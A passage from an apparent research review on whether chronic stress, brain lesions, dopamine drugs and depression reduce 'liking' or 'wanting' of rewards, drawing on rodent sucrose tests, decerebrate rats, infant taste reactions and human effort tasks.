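| Length of bouts, males | Rose at both bottles | Sugar bouts became shorter relative to water bouts |

The definition of a bout is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Verharen and colleagues got the same outcomes with cutoffs from half a second to ten seconds, although they did not require a minimum of four licks.

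Access to food is a more likely reason. Wulff and colleagues describe the mice in the other study as food-deprived. Those mice had eaten freely until the test began but then had no food for most of the night, so the sugar was their only source of calories. Stress could have lowered their preference partly by changing how hungry they became. The mice in the home-cage study could always eat chow, and cutting this to about half the normal amount for a night did not significantly change their preference.

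The two treatments changed total drinking in opposite directions, which also suggests that they put the mice in different states. One group may have been thirsty, and the other sluggish or less interested in drinking anything. "Chronic stress" covers many procedures, and there is no strong reason to expect them all to affect the same component of reward.

Stressed males in each study directed a smaller share of their bouts to sugar, but the studies had different results for bout length, the most direct evidence of liking. The evidence for reduced seeking is therefore stronger than the evidence for reduced liking, especially since females in the second study also chose sugar less often without a reliable change in the bout-length ratio. But choosing sugar less often can reflect poor memory or learning as well as reduced wanting.

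Brief stress gave more consistent results. After a single four-hour session, Wulff and colleagues' mice had fewer but longer bouts at the sugar bottle, but their overall preference did not change. In Verharen and colleagues' males, a similar period of restraint raised ρ and lowered the learning rate, and these changes canceled each other out in the preference score. Neither study found a loss of liking after brief stress, and in both, the usual percentage alone would have missed the effects in males.

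### Rats that take shorter drinks

Some rats do show the pattern expected from reduced liking. Many researchers use the Wistar Kyoto rat, an inbred strain, as a model of depression, partly because it is unusually vulnerable to stress. Wright and colleagues compared 24 males of this strain with 24 ordinary Wistar rats, and exposed half of each group to mild stress three times a week. The rats could drink from one spout at a time for a few minutes, so they did not have to choose between bottles.

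The Wistar Kyoto rats had much shorter bouts of licking than the ordinary rats. Their bouts still got longer as the sugar solution got stronger, but by less. They also drank less, though this difference disappeared or became much smaller once the researchers allowed for the rats' lower body weight. Mildly stressed rats of both strains drank less than unstressed rats, even allowing for weight, but their bouts were just as long. If each lick takes in about the same amount, the stressed rats must have had fewer bouts.

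In this experiment, a rat's strain mainly affected how long its bouts lasted, and stress mainly affected how many it had. On the usual reading, the strain has a deficit in liking and the stress reduced seeking. But the stressed rats also lived alone in bare cages, while the others lived in pairs with tubes and gnawing sticks, so the apparent effect of stress may come from isolation or boredom as much as from the stressors.

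The Wistar Kyoto rats could also anticipate a better reward. On some days, the experimenters followed a 4% sugar solution with a 32% one, and on other days with more of the 4% solution. Ordinary rats drink less of the first solution when they expect the stronger one, and the Wistar Kyoto rats cut back by a normal amount. This makes it less likely that their short bouts of drinking came from a general failure to notice or remember rewards. The short bouts may still have come from anxiety, since a nervous rat might keep stopping to look around.

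*Reduced Cacna1c Expression Produces Anhedonic Reactions to Palatable Sucrose in Rats* (Gasalla, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar deficit in rats with a mutation in one copy of *Cacna1c*. The gene codes for part of a calcium channel in neurons, and variants of the human gene raise the risk of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and depression. In the first of three experiments, with 87 rats, the mutants drank about as much sugar as their normal littermates but in shorter bouts. They must therefore have drunk more often, which one would not expect of rats that had lost interest in seeking sugar.

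These rats are among the better candidates for animals that have consummatory anhedonia but still seek rewards, though the effect was uneven. It narrowly missed statistical significance in the second experiment. In the third it was significant overall, but it appeared in females only with strong sugar and in males only with weak sugar. The mutation may also affect how the rats lick, and the experimenters did not measure how hard the rats would work.

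Gasalla and colleagues expected stress to make the deficit worse. They exposed some rats to a forced swim, a high platform and mild foot shocks over three days. Rats stressed shortly after weaning had longer bouts as adults, which would suggest greater liking, and rats stressed as adults showed no clear change. Three days is much shorter than the weeks of stress in the mouse studies, but together with the Wistar Kyoto results, these findings are evidence that stress does not reliably shorten bouts.

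Infusing sugar into the animals' mouths would better test whether stress reduces liking. Wright and colleagues say they measured licking partly because implanted tubes last only a limited time, and partly because infusion separates an animal's reactions from its voluntary drinking. That separation is an advantage when measuring liking. Neither Wulff and colleagues nor Verharen and colleagues ran this test. If stress had only reduced seeking in Wulff and colleagues' susceptible males, they should have shown normal tongue protrusions to infused sugar, while a loss of liking in Verharen and colleagues' males should have reduced these protrusions.

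The closest comparison among the studies described so far is the one in which adolescent female rats showed blunted hedonic responses after recovering from activity-based anorexia. This suggests that a harsh experience can reduce liking reactions, but anorexia involves severe weight loss and may have different effects from noise, confinement or attacks by other mice.

### Work for food after social defeat

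Many studies of depression-like states combine sucrose preference with a measure of work and treat both as signs of anhedonia. The review *Dysregulation of Hedonic Processing in Chronic Pain* (Cerqueira-Nunes, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes mice with a nerve injury that preferred sucrose less and also responded less for food, although they could move normally. Reduced wanting could explain both results without any loss of liking, because both measures depend on seeking. In another experiment in the review, stimulating dopamine neurons restored injured animals' responding for sucrose. Given what dopamine does in other experiments, this fits a loss of motivation better than a loss of pleasure.

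Evertse, Alves-Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Transient impact of chronic social stress on effort-based reward motivation*, asked how long stress reduces the willingness to work. They trained male mice to poke their noses into a hole to get slightly sweet pellets from a dispenser attached to the home cage. Chow was always available, because restricting food is itself stressful and might affect stressed mice differently from unstressed ones. For ten days, the experimenters put each mouse in the cages of larger, aggressive males, which attacked it briefly three times a day.

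On the tenth day, the mice worked for 24 hours on a progressive-ratio schedule on which the tenth pellet required about 32 pokes and the twentieth about 268. Defeated mice made fewer pokes and earned fewer pellets than undefeated ones. They also poked less into a second hole that never produced food, so they may have been less active in general. A week later, the two groups worked equally hard. The experimenters repeated the later test with mice that had not taken the earlier one and again found no difference, although the defeated mice still had enlarged adrenal glands three weeks after the stress.

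The stress hormone corticosterone may have caused the temporary drop. Its level was high in defeated mice on the tenth day and normal a week later. When the experimenters raised undefeated mice to the same high level by adding the hormone to their drinking water, the mice poked less often for food but no less often into the useless hole. Reduced wanting therefore explains the hormone's effect better than general inactivity does. But as with any break point, the mice may instead have found the work harder or the pellets less enjoyable.

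In both sucrose studies, researchers tested the mice within about a day of the last chronic stressor, when defeated mice would still have been working less for food. The lower preferences they recorded may therefore have been partly an after-effect of recent stress. A second test a week or more later could have shown whether the mice recovered.

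## Taste reactions in animals and infants without a working forebrain

Rats and newborn babies without a working forebrain can still stick out their tongues at sugar. Many researchers think conscious feeling depends on the forebrain, especially the cortex, so this reaction might occur in an animal that feels nothing. A stressed mouse that still reacts this way may therefore feel no pleasure.

### Rats with a disconnected forebrain

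To decerebrate a rat, a surgeon cuts across its brain at the midbrain. The brainstem below the cut still receives taste signals from the mouth and moves the face, but it no longer receives signals from the forebrain. Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, found that such rats ingested some tastes and rejected others, with the same movements as intact rats. They concluded that circuits in the lower brainstem produce these reactions.

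A companion paper, *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, compared 10 decerebrate rats with 12 intact ones. The decerebrate rats did almost nothing on their own except groom, but a pinch on the tail or water on the fur could make them run, jump and climb with good coordination. A complex movement that looks purposeful is therefore not good evidence that the forebrain is involved.

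The same paper describes 10 "thalamic" rats, which kept the thalamus, a structure that relays signals to the cortex, but lost the forebrain above it. In many ways they behaved more normally than the decerebrate rats, climbing the cage and examining objects with their snouts. But their taste reactions were less normal, even though they had kept more of the brain. They made only the rejection movements that normally go with quinine, whatever they tasted.

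Grill and Norgren repeatedly followed a new taste with illness caused by lithium chloride. Intact rats learned to reject the taste, but decerebrate rats kept accepting it and made as many ingestive movements as before. Aversion learning was therefore a useful test of whether dopamine-depleted rats still had a connected forebrain.

The effect of hunger is less clear. Castro and colleagues write that decerebrate rats' reactions no longer change with hunger, but Grill and Norgren found that decerebrate rats, like intact ones, ingested a taste when hungry that they had rejected when full. The two claims may concern different measures, since a hungry rat could stop rejecting a taste without making more positive reactions to sugar. The brainstem plausibly responds to hunger to some extent on its own, because nerves from the stomach enter it directly. If so, hunger would be a less decisive test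 of forebrain control than Castro and colleagues' account implies, including in dopamine-depleted rats.

By inference, an emulated rat could stick out its tongue in response to sugar even if the simulation of its forebrain had failed completely. An engineer who checked only whether the rat reacted to sweet and bitter tastes would miss the failure.

### Infants born without a forebrain

Jacob Steiner, whose research on babies' faces inspired the rat test, reviewed his findings in *Taste-acceptance and taste-aversion reflected by behavioral manifestations in man and animals* (1997). When adults tasted sugar, they licked or smacked their lips and often smiled briefly. When they tasted quinine, they shut their eyes tightly, gaped and turned their heads away. Newborns made the same faces three to ten hours after birth, before their first feed.

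Steiner also tested newborns with anencephaly, in which most of the forebrain never develops, and hydranencephaly, in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres. These infants had not yet fed either. He reported that they reacted to tastes just as other newborns did and concluded that the brainstem is mainly responsible for the response, which he named the gustofacial reflex.

Infants with these conditions are rare, so the conclusion rests on very few cases. When Steiner extended it to smells, he relied on one more infant. The malformations also vary, and some forebrain tissue may survive. The rat experiments are stronger evidence because the surgeon chooses where to cut, but the infant cases add support by agreeing with them. Neither kind of evidence shows that the forebrain contributes nothing to taste reactions in a healthy adult. Even a healthy newborn's forebrain is immature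 and may not yet affect taste reactions much.

Steiner found comparable reactions in newly hatched chicks and even in a freshwater prawn. He thought the labels "pleasure" and "displeasure" could mislead in a biological context, and suggested distinguishing instead between stimuli that signal something acceptable and those that signal something to avoid. A brainstem could sort tastes that way without any feeling.

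### How the forebrain controls the reactions

Castro and colleagues describe the control of taste reactions as hierarchical. The forebrain combines a taste with information about the body's needs and past experience, then sends signals that change which movements the brainstem produces. Similarly, the brainstem keeps a person breathing during sleep, and the forebrain changes the breathing when the person speaks or sings.

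Rats' disgust at sugar after damage to the ventral pallidum is the clearest example of this control, but researchers took several decades to identify the site. In 1962, Teitelbaum and Epstein destroyed the lateral hypothalamus in rats, which then stopped eating. When an experimenter put sweetened milk in their mouths, the rats resisted and let it dribble out. Teitelbaum and Epstein thought that food had become highly aversive to the rats. However, the lesions were large and reached forward into the ventral pallidum.

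Later researchers made smaller lesions. Schallert and Whishaw found that damage to the front half of the lateral hypothalamus caused both disgust and refusal to eat, while damage to the back half caused only refusal. Cromwell and Berridge then used a toxin that kills neurons to make still smaller lesions in the hypothalamus, the ventral pallidum and several nearby areas. Rats stopped eating after damage to either the hypothalamus or the ventral pallidum, but only damage to the ventral pallidum made them show disgust at sugar. Ho and Berridge narrowed the site to the back half of the ventral pallidum. According to Castro and colleagues' 2015 review, this is the only known site where damage causes disgust at sugar.

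Temporarily silencing these neurons also causes disgust, so the reaction is unlikely to come from general ill health or from the brain slowly reorganizing after injury.

These rats still have the brainstem circuits that produce tongue protrusions, but sugar makes them gape. A decerebrate rat also lacks the influence of the ventral pallidum, yet it accepts sugar. One explanation is that some structure between the midbrain and the ventral pallidum promotes rejection, and the ventral pallidum normally restrains it. Cutting through the midbrain would disconnect both from the brainstem circuits. The thalamic rats may have rejected everything because they kept the structure that promotes rejection but lost the ventral pallidum's restraint on it.

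A positive reaction to sugar, such as tongue protrusion, is therefore evidence about the forebrain in an intact rat but not in a decerebrate one. If the intact rat's forebrain had treated the sugar as bad, it could have turned the reaction into a gape, so the positive reaction is evidence that it did not.

### Liking without awareness

Even an animal with a working forebrain might have a liking reaction that it does not feel. Only people can report whether they feel something, so the most direct evidence comes from them. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) tried to produce a positive or negative reaction that people would not notice (*Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*).

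In the first of two experiments, 39 students rated how thirsty they were and then judged on a computer whether faces were male or female. Just before each face, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to notice. These hidden faces were neutral in eight practice rounds. In the next eight rounds, each student saw hidden faces that were all happy, all neutral or all angry. In a later test, the students tried to pick out the hidden faces from pairs and were right 51.6% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

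The students then poured themselves a lemon-lime drink and drank as much as they liked. They rated their mood either just before or just after. The hidden faces had no reliable effect on the students as a whole, but they did affect those who were thirsty. For students whose thirst was one standard deviation above average, the researchers' statistical model estimated these amounts:

| Hidden faces | Poured | Drunk | Mood (−5 to 5) |
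|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml | 2.34 |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml | 1.70 |

Thirsty students drank almost four times as much after being shown happy faces as after angry ones. Their mood did not improve after the happy faces. It was slightly worse than after the angry ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, 29 students took a single sip of the drink and rated it. Thirsty students wanted more of it after happy faces. Those who rated it immediately would also pay more, an estimated 38 cents a can compared with 10 cents after angry faces. The students' mood again showed no reliable change on a questionnaire covering 20 feelings, such as "excited" and "irritable".

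Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, presented such effects as unconscious liking. They proposed that a happy face causes a positive reaction that the person does not feel, and that this reaction influences how the person treats the drink. But the faces did not change how delicious or sweet the students said the drink was. Winkielman and colleagues explain the results as a change in the drink's incentive value, which is closer to wanting than to liking as this report uses those terms.

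A mood rating does not measure how much someone enjoys a sip. The deliciousness rating measured this most directly, and it stayed the same. At most, the experiments show that a hidden face can change how much thirsty people want a drink without changing how they say they feel. They do not show people having a stronger liking reaction to a taste without feeling more pleasure from it.

The effect itself may not be reliable. It depended on thirst, and the difference in price came from only about half of a group of 29. In a further round of each experiment, the researchers swapped which students saw happy faces and which saw angry ones, and found no effect. They suggest that the students had become used to the faces or had already settled their opinion of the drink. Either is possible, but the effect would also tend to disappear if the first result was due to chance.

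Experiments that use hidden or unnoticed cues to influence behavior generally have a poor reputation. *Unconscious Emotions* (2021), a critique on the psychology replication blog Replication Index, calls this research a "posterchild of the replication crisis" and urges researchers to stop citing its older papers as credible evidence. It blames questionable research practices, such as trying several analyses and reporting the ones that work. This general criticism doesn't show that this particular finding is false, but it is a good reason to want a much larger replication before relying on the finding.

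### From a reaction to a feeling

There is better evidence that taste reactions and felt pleasure usually go together in people. Steiner describes experiments in which healthy young adults rated how pleasant tastes and smells were, while two evaluators independently rated the participants' facial expressions without knowing which taste or smell had been given. The two kinds of rating correlated substantially, which supports inferring pleasure from a healthy person's facial expression. But if the tastes and smells ranged from very pleasant to very unpleasant, the correlation would not show that small differences in expression match small differences in enjoyment.

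Facial reactions and reported pleasure can also differ. Steiner reports that depressed patients made much weaker positive faces when they tasted something sweet, but still gave adequate ratings of the taste. This shows that a weak reaction can accompany normal pleasure, or at least a normal report of it, only if the patients were rating the taste's pleasantness rather than its sweetness.

Rats cannot rate tastes, so what their reactions reveal about feeling depends on whether those reactions are simple reflexes. If they are, a tongue protrusion may have no more to do with feeling than a knee jerk does. Castro and colleagues argue that a simple reflex would not be under so much forebrain control. That argument is incomplete, because the brain also adjusts the knee jerk, which gets stronger when a person clenches their teeth. But taste reactions also change in the same directions as people's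 reports of pleasantness, so some part of the brain must be evaluating the taste, whether or not the evaluation is conscious.

On the strict reflex view, the presence or absence of a normal taste reaction would show only whether the taste pathway, brainstem circuits and muscles all work, and would not be evidence about pleasure.

Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, take an intermediate position. They suggest that further brain mechanisms may turn a core liking reaction into felt pleasure. *Pleasure of the brain* similarly describes core liking as something that may help cause conscious pleasure but is not itself open to introspection. Berridge and Kringelbach argue that liking reactions have always had useful effects on behavior and the body, so they could have evolved before the mechanisms that make pleasure conscious. Their argument makes unfelt liking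 plausible, but it is not evidence that any particular rat has it. They also call the mechanisms of conscious pleasure "elusive", so nobody can yet check a rat's brain for them.

Winkielman, Berridge and Sher (2011), in *Emotion, Consciousness, and Social Behavior*, suggest that an emotion may become conscious when the cortex represents what deeper structures are doing and influences them in return. They describe a patient in a vegetative state who showed no clear sign of awareness. When anyone made a loud noise or tried to feed or bathe him, he clenched his teeth, stiffened and screamed as if in a rage, while his skin flushed and his blood pressure rose. If he was unaware, a coordinated emotional reaction can occur without feeling, but the lack of clear signs is only weak evidence that he was.

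On this view, a normal taste reaction in a rat with a working forebrain shows that one ingredient of pleasure is present, but the rat enjoys the sugar only if its brain also does whatever makes liking conscious. If a rat loses the reaction but can still taste and move its mouth, it may have no core liking from which its brain could build a feeling. Losing the reaction would therefore be better evidence of lost pleasure than a normal reaction would be of pleasure.

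This view's implications for infants without a forebrain are less clear. Winkielman, Berridge and Sher cite these infants' facial reactions as evidence that the brainstem is important for basic emotional reactions. But they also say that a reaction counts as emotional only if the organism assesses something as good or bad and responds with several systems together, such as the muscles, heart and hormones. A facial movement alone does not meet that standard. And if forebrain control distinguishes liking from a reflex, as Castro and colleagues imply, the infants' smiles are not clear cases of liking.

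In 2007 the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness without a cortex, partly because children with hydranencephaly can be awake and alert, smile and laugh. If he is right, the lack of a forebrain does not show that Steiner's infants felt nothing when they tasted sugar. But someone who doubts that a newborn's lip-smacking reflects feeling can raise the same doubt about an older child's laugh, so the children's behavior alone cannot settle whether feeling requires a cortex.

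Even if the upper brainstem can support feeling, an animal may not feel every movement that its lower brainstem produces. Whether Merker's argument extends to decerebrate rats also depends on how much of the upper brainstem remains connected below the cut. If it does extend to them, a normal taste reaction would be some evidence of felt pleasure even in an animal without a forebrain, and by inference in an emulation of only a brainstem. A missing reaction could still result from a fault in the movement circuits. Gaping at sugar, as rats do after damage to the ventral pallidum, would be more worrying than no reaction, because the animal might find the sugar unpleasant.

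## People with depression or altered dopamine

Unlike rats, people can report whether they enjoy a reward, so human studies can check whether those who work less for rewards still enjoy them, as the animal results suggest. The main weakness of these studies is that researchers rarely measure effort and pleasure with the same reward. Most effort tasks pay money and most tests of pleasure use sugar, so a patient who scores low on only one may simply respond differently to money and sugar.

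### An easy task or a hard one

In *Worth the ‘EEfRT’?*, Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009) adapted Salamone's choice between lever pressing and free chow into a computer game for people, the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task. On each trial, the player chooses an easy or a hard task. The easy task takes 30 button presses in 7 seconds with the index finger of the dominant hand and pays $1.00. The hard task takes 100 presses in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand and pays between $1.24 and $4.30. The screen shows the odds of being paid for finishing the task, which are 12%, 50% or 88% and are the same for both tasks.

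Suppose a trial offers $3.60 for the hard task at 50% odds. The easy task is worth 50 cents on average and the hard one $1.80, so the 70 extra presses add an average of $1.30. At 12% odds, they add only about 31 cents.

The players had 20 minutes, and a hard trial took about twice as long as an easy one. The experimenters chose this design so that always picking the same task would not be the best strategy. But they paid out only two winning trials, drawn at random, so playing more trials did not increase a player's earnings. Someone who worked this out would have chosen the hard task almost every time, so some of the differences between players may reflect strategy. Ability is a less likely explanation, because every player completed at least 96% of the tasks.

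The 61 players, mostly students, also filled in questionnaires, and those with higher anhedonia scores chose the hard task less often. The correlation was −0.28 at 50% odds (anhedonia accounted for about 8% of the variation between players) and close to zero at 88% odds. The link was strongest for large prizes at 50% odds. Treadway and colleagues had predicted this because, in animals, large, uncertain rewards release the most dopamine in the accumbens. But they did not measure dopamine, and the players may have differed less at 88% odds simply because the hard task was then an obvious choice.

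Most items on the anhedonia questionnaire are about pleasure, so the correlation is between reduced effort and reduced reported pleasure. It does not show that these players had lost wanting but not liking.

### Effort in patients with depression

Treadway, Bossaller and colleagues (2012), in *Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder*, gave the game to depressed patients and healthy volunteers. According to the review *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, the patients were less willing than the volunteers to work for larger prizes, and the size of the prize and the odds of winning affected their choices less. Sabherwal, Peña and colleagues (2026) overlook this study when they state, in *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research*, that nobody has validated the game in depressed patients.

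The most recent meta-analysis, *Effort-Based Decision Making in Psychopathology* (Pillny, Renz and colleagues, 2026), combined 68 studies that used this game, grip-force tasks, progressive-ratio schedules or similar tests. It reports each group's difference from healthy people as Hedges's g, the gap between the group averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A negative value means the group worked less than healthy people.

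| Group | Effect sizes combined | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 27 | −0.28 | −0.45 to −0.12 |
| Bipolar disorder | 12 | −0.39 | −0.62 to −0.16 |
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | 51 | −0.40 | −0.49 to −0.30 |
| High anhedonia, low motivation or mild depression, without a diagnosis | 15 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 |

The result for depression comes from 967 patients. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.28 means that about 61% of healthy people work more than the average patient, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Depression therefore reduces effort on these tasks slightly on average, and many patients work as hard as the average healthy person. Results varied between studies more than chance would explain.

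The last row of the table suggests that anhedonia without a diagnosis does not reduce effort, which conflicts with the 2009 result. *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation* also found that people with high and low anhedonia scores pushed a joystick equally hard for rewards. Among patients, anhedonia does seem to reduce effort. *Physical- and Cognitive-Effort-Based Decision-Making in Depression* reports that the more anhedonic of 44 patients were less motivated to make a physical effort, but not a mental one. *Major Depression Symptom Severity Associations* (2024) likewise links anhedonia to a stronger aversion to physical effort.

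A patient might also choose the easy task because they are tired. Fatigue is a central symptom of depression, and Steward, Culbreth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* that it affects patients' choices about mental effort. Medication may also influence choices, because most studies included patients taking antidepressants, which can dull the brain's response to rewards.

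### Less reward, more effort or a general reluctance

In the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task, the better-paid option is always the harder one. A patient who avoids it may care less about money or mind the work more. A rat's break point is ambiguous in the same way. Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, used a task that varies reward and effort separately. Each offer shows a tree with 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples, which stand for points. To win them, the player must squeeze a handle for three seconds at 20, 40, 60 or 80% of their own maximum force. The player can accept or refuse each offer, and chance plays no part.

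The researchers fitted a mathematical model to 80 choices from each player. In simplified form:

tendency to accept = K + (R × apples) − cost of effort

R is the player's sensitivity to reward, and offers become less attractive as the required force rises. K is a general tendency to accept offers, regardless of the reward or effort. If patients cared less about rewards, they should have a low R and respond less to extra apples. If they minded effort more, they should refuse the hardest offers especially often. A low K would make them refuse more offers of every kind.

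None of the participants were taking medication. The 41 currently depressed and 46 recovered participants together accepted fewer offers than the 93 people who had never been depressed, by 0.38 standard deviations. The main difference was in K. Valton and colleagues did not find the lower sensitivity to reward or the higher sensitivity to effort that they had predicted in the depressed group.

That difference might have been weaker if the group without depression had not included 36 close relatives of depressed people. In pairwise comparisons, both the depressed and the recovered participants accepted fewer offers than these relatives, but the researchers report no reliable difference between either group and the volunteers without a family history of depression.

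According to Pillny and colleagues' summary, Vinckier and colleagues found instead that 20 patients with depression and 15 with bipolar disorder were more sensitive to effort than healthy people across seven tasks, but no less sensitive to reward. Greater effort sensitivity was associated with apathy, but not with anhedonia or the severity of depression. Pillny and colleagues conclude that increased effort sensitivity is the best-replicated explanation for depressed patients' choices. They count Valton and colleagues' result as broadly supportive because those patients also did less work. But Valton and colleagues estimated effort sensitivity directly and found no change in it, so their result counts against that explanation.

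The two studies do agree that the patients were about as sensitive to reward as healthy people. This is some evidence against a loss of liking, since people who enjoy rewards less should respond less to increases in reward. The evidence is weak, though, because participants don't eat the apples and may value points or money without getting immediate pleasure from them.

The meta-analysis also leaves open whether depression reduces sensitivity to reward or reduces effort by a similar amount for all rewards. The gap between depressed and healthy people was −0.11 for small rewards and −0.31 for large ones, which would fit reduced sensitivity. But the changes in the gap from small to medium rewards and from medium to large were not statistically significant, so a similar reduction for all rewards is equally possible.

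### How sugar tastes to people with depression

The nearest human equivalent of infusing sugar into a rat's mouth is to have people taste sugar solutions and rate them. Sabherwal and colleagues describe a test in which participants hold solutions of up to 40% sucrose in their mouths for five seconds, then spit them out and rinse. The weakest solution that a participant recognizes as sweet is their detection threshold. Participants also rate how pleasant five concentrations taste. As with infusion, the results should depend little on wanting.

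Depressed patients rated the sugar about as pleasant as healthy people did, but they had higher detection thresholds. A high threshold can be mistaken for anhedonia, although it measures sensation rather than pleasure. Suppose a healthy person first notices sweetness at 0.5% sucrose and a patient at 1%. A 0.7% solution tastes like water to the patient, who will find it neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Both people can taste a 10% solution, and the patient may enjoy it just as much. A patient who had lost liking would recognize the 10% solution as sweet but not enjoy it, so ratings measure pleasure when everyone can taste the solution.

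A high taste threshold can reflect caution rather than a duller sense of taste. Someone who waits to be certain before calling a solution sweet will have a higher threshold than an equally sensitive person who guesses early, and depressed people may be more hesitant. Asking participants to pick the sweet cup from a pair would reduce this problem, because everyone would have to choose, even when unsure.

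Some findings point the other way. Sabherwal and colleagues report that the same patients had lower scores for pleasure and higher scores for displeasure, but don't explain how the researchers obtained these scores. They probably come from a questionnaire about pleasure in general, since otherwise they would fit poorly with the patients' normal sugar ratings. People with more physical anhedonia, whether or not they were patients, also found the sugar less pleasant. The patients' normal average could therefore hide a minority who enjoy sweet tastes less.

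Facial reactions and ratings can also disagree, as they did in Steiner's depressed patients. If the face is the better measure of liking, as researchers assume for rats, these patients' weak reactions to sweet tastes show a liking deficit that they did not report. But depression can weaken all facial expressions, so the reactions may be poor evidence of how much the patients liked the tastes.

Other measures of pleasure in the moment mostly agree with the sugar ratings. Valton and colleagues cite several studies to support the view that depressed people's pleasure is relatively preserved during enjoyable experiences, even though they often say they have lost it. Both can be true if patients underestimate how much they would enjoy something or seldom do the things they would enjoy.

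The threshold results suggest that stressed mice may show a low preference for sucrose because it tastes weaker to them. After ten days of attacks by other mice, mice given five-second access to various solutions responded less to sweet and savory tastes, while their responses to salty, sour and bitter ones changed little. They may have tasted the sugar less strongly or enjoyed it less. Sabherwal and colleagues point out that this test does not measure a detection threshold. By inference, an emulated mouse that ignored weak sugar could have a fault in its simulated taste receptors and no loss of liking.

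### Dopamine drugs and Parkinson's disease

Depression changes sleep, appetite, attention and much else, so it is a poor test of what dopamine does. Giving healthy people drugs that alter dopamine is closer to the animal experiments. Pillny and colleagues cite studies in humans and animals in which blocking or depleting dopamine made subjects choose easier options, while drugs that increase dopamine signaling appear to have the opposite effect.

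Berridge and Robinson reviewed how people on dopamine blockers rate their pleasure and concluded that conscious pleasure persists. Brauer and de Wit (1997), for example, reported that even a high dose of pimozide, the drug from Wise's experiment, did not block the euphoria that volunteers felt after taking amphetamine. Amphetamine raises dopamine, so if dopamine causes the euphoria, one would expect pimozide to block it. But a dose that is safe for volunteers may leave many dopamine receptors unblocked. Berridge and Robinson also discuss euphoria from dopamine-raising drugs as a possible problem for their theory.

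Korb and colleagues (2020) ran the human experiment that comes closest to the rat studies, reported in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption of social and nonsocial rewards*. They gave 131 healthy volunteers the dopamine blocker amisulpride, the opioid blocker naltrexone or a placebo. The rewards were sweet drinks and gentle strokes on the arm. For each reward, the volunteers rated how much they wanted and liked it and squeezed a handle to obtain it, while electrodes on the face recorded activity in the muscles used in smiling and frowning.

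Both drugs reduced effort and increased negative facial reactions while the volunteers waited for a reward, especially a drink. Only the opioid blocker reduced smiling when they received a reward they liked. This matches the pattern in rats, where dopamine affects wanting and opioids affect both wanting and liking.

Neither drug, however, changed the volunteers' ratings of wanting and liking. The people who received naltrexone smiled less but reported as much pleasure as the others. They may have had a weaker liking reaction without feeling any difference, or the ratings may have been too coarse to show a small loss of pleasure. The result supports treating effort and facial reactions as separate measures, but it does not show that a change in facial reactions changes felt pleasure.

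Parkinson's disease resembles the toxin experiments because it kills midbrain neurons that supply the forebrain with dopamine. Valton and colleagues reported that patients with Parkinson's were less willing to work for small rewards in the apple task, especially if they had marked apathy. Weakness alone is unlikely to explain this, because the task sets the required force as a percentage of each person's maximum.

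*Taste responses in patients with Parkinson's disease* (Sienkiewicz-Jarosz et al., 2005) found no major change in how patients responded to pleasant and unpleasant tastes. Together with the effort results, this resembles what Berridge and Robinson found in rats. But patients lose less of their dopamine than the rats did, and the loss is usually smaller in the accumbens than in the regions that control movement. Many patients also take medication that restores some dopamine. Their normal ratings therefore cannot show that people can enjoy a taste without dopamine.

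### Music and dopamine

The main evidence in people against the split between liking and wanting comes from research on music. Ferreri and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, tested 27 volunteers three times, once with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, once with the dopamine blocker risperidone and once with an inactive pill. They reported their pleasure as they listened and could offer their own money to buy songs. Levodopa increased both their pleasure and their willingness to pay, and risperidone reduced both. If dopamine affected only wanting, reported pleasure should not have changed.

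Risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors and makes people drowsy, which could make music less enjoyable. But this would not explain why levodopa had the opposite effect.

A better reply is that much of the pleasure of music comes from anticipation. A listener who knows a song waits for the chorus, and may report excitement about what is coming as pleasure in what is playing. Dopamine could then raise the ratings by strengthening wanting from moment to moment. A sweet taste involves much less anticipation, so dopamine might change reported pleasure in music but not in sweet tastes. This explanation is plausible but needs its own test, such as comparing the drugs' effects on the build-up to a favorite passage with their effects on the passage itself. Without such a test, researchers could use the explanation to defend the theory against any result in which dopamine changes pleasure.

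The simpler interpretation is that dopamine contributes to the felt pleasure of music. This would not contradict the taste experiments, which concern a different reward and measure a reaction rather than a feeling, but it would mean that results for sugar can't be generalized to every kind of pleasure.

### Whether the scales measure liking and wanting

Appetite researchers often show people pictures of food and ask how pleasant a mouthful would be, which they call liking, and how much they want some, which they call wanting. In *You Say it's Liking, I Say it's Wanting*, the psychologist Remco Havermans (2011) argued that such measures do not isolate the processes Berridge described. People looking at a picture of cake can only predict how pleasant it would be, and they are likely to consider that prediction when they say how much they want it. The two answers then tend to agree, and when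 they differ it is hard to say why.

Havermans's objection is strong for wanting. A rating records a considered desire rather than incentive salience, so the cocaine users who called both buttons worthless would have scored zero on a wanting scale. Similarly, in Korb and colleagues' experiment, amisulpride reduced effort on the handle but did not change the ratings of wanting.

The objection also applies to some tasks that do not use scales. Someone playing the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task reads the prize and the odds and has five seconds to decide. That choice may depend more on a considered desire for money than on incentive salience. It is much better evidence of incentive salience when rats press harder as a sugar cue appears.

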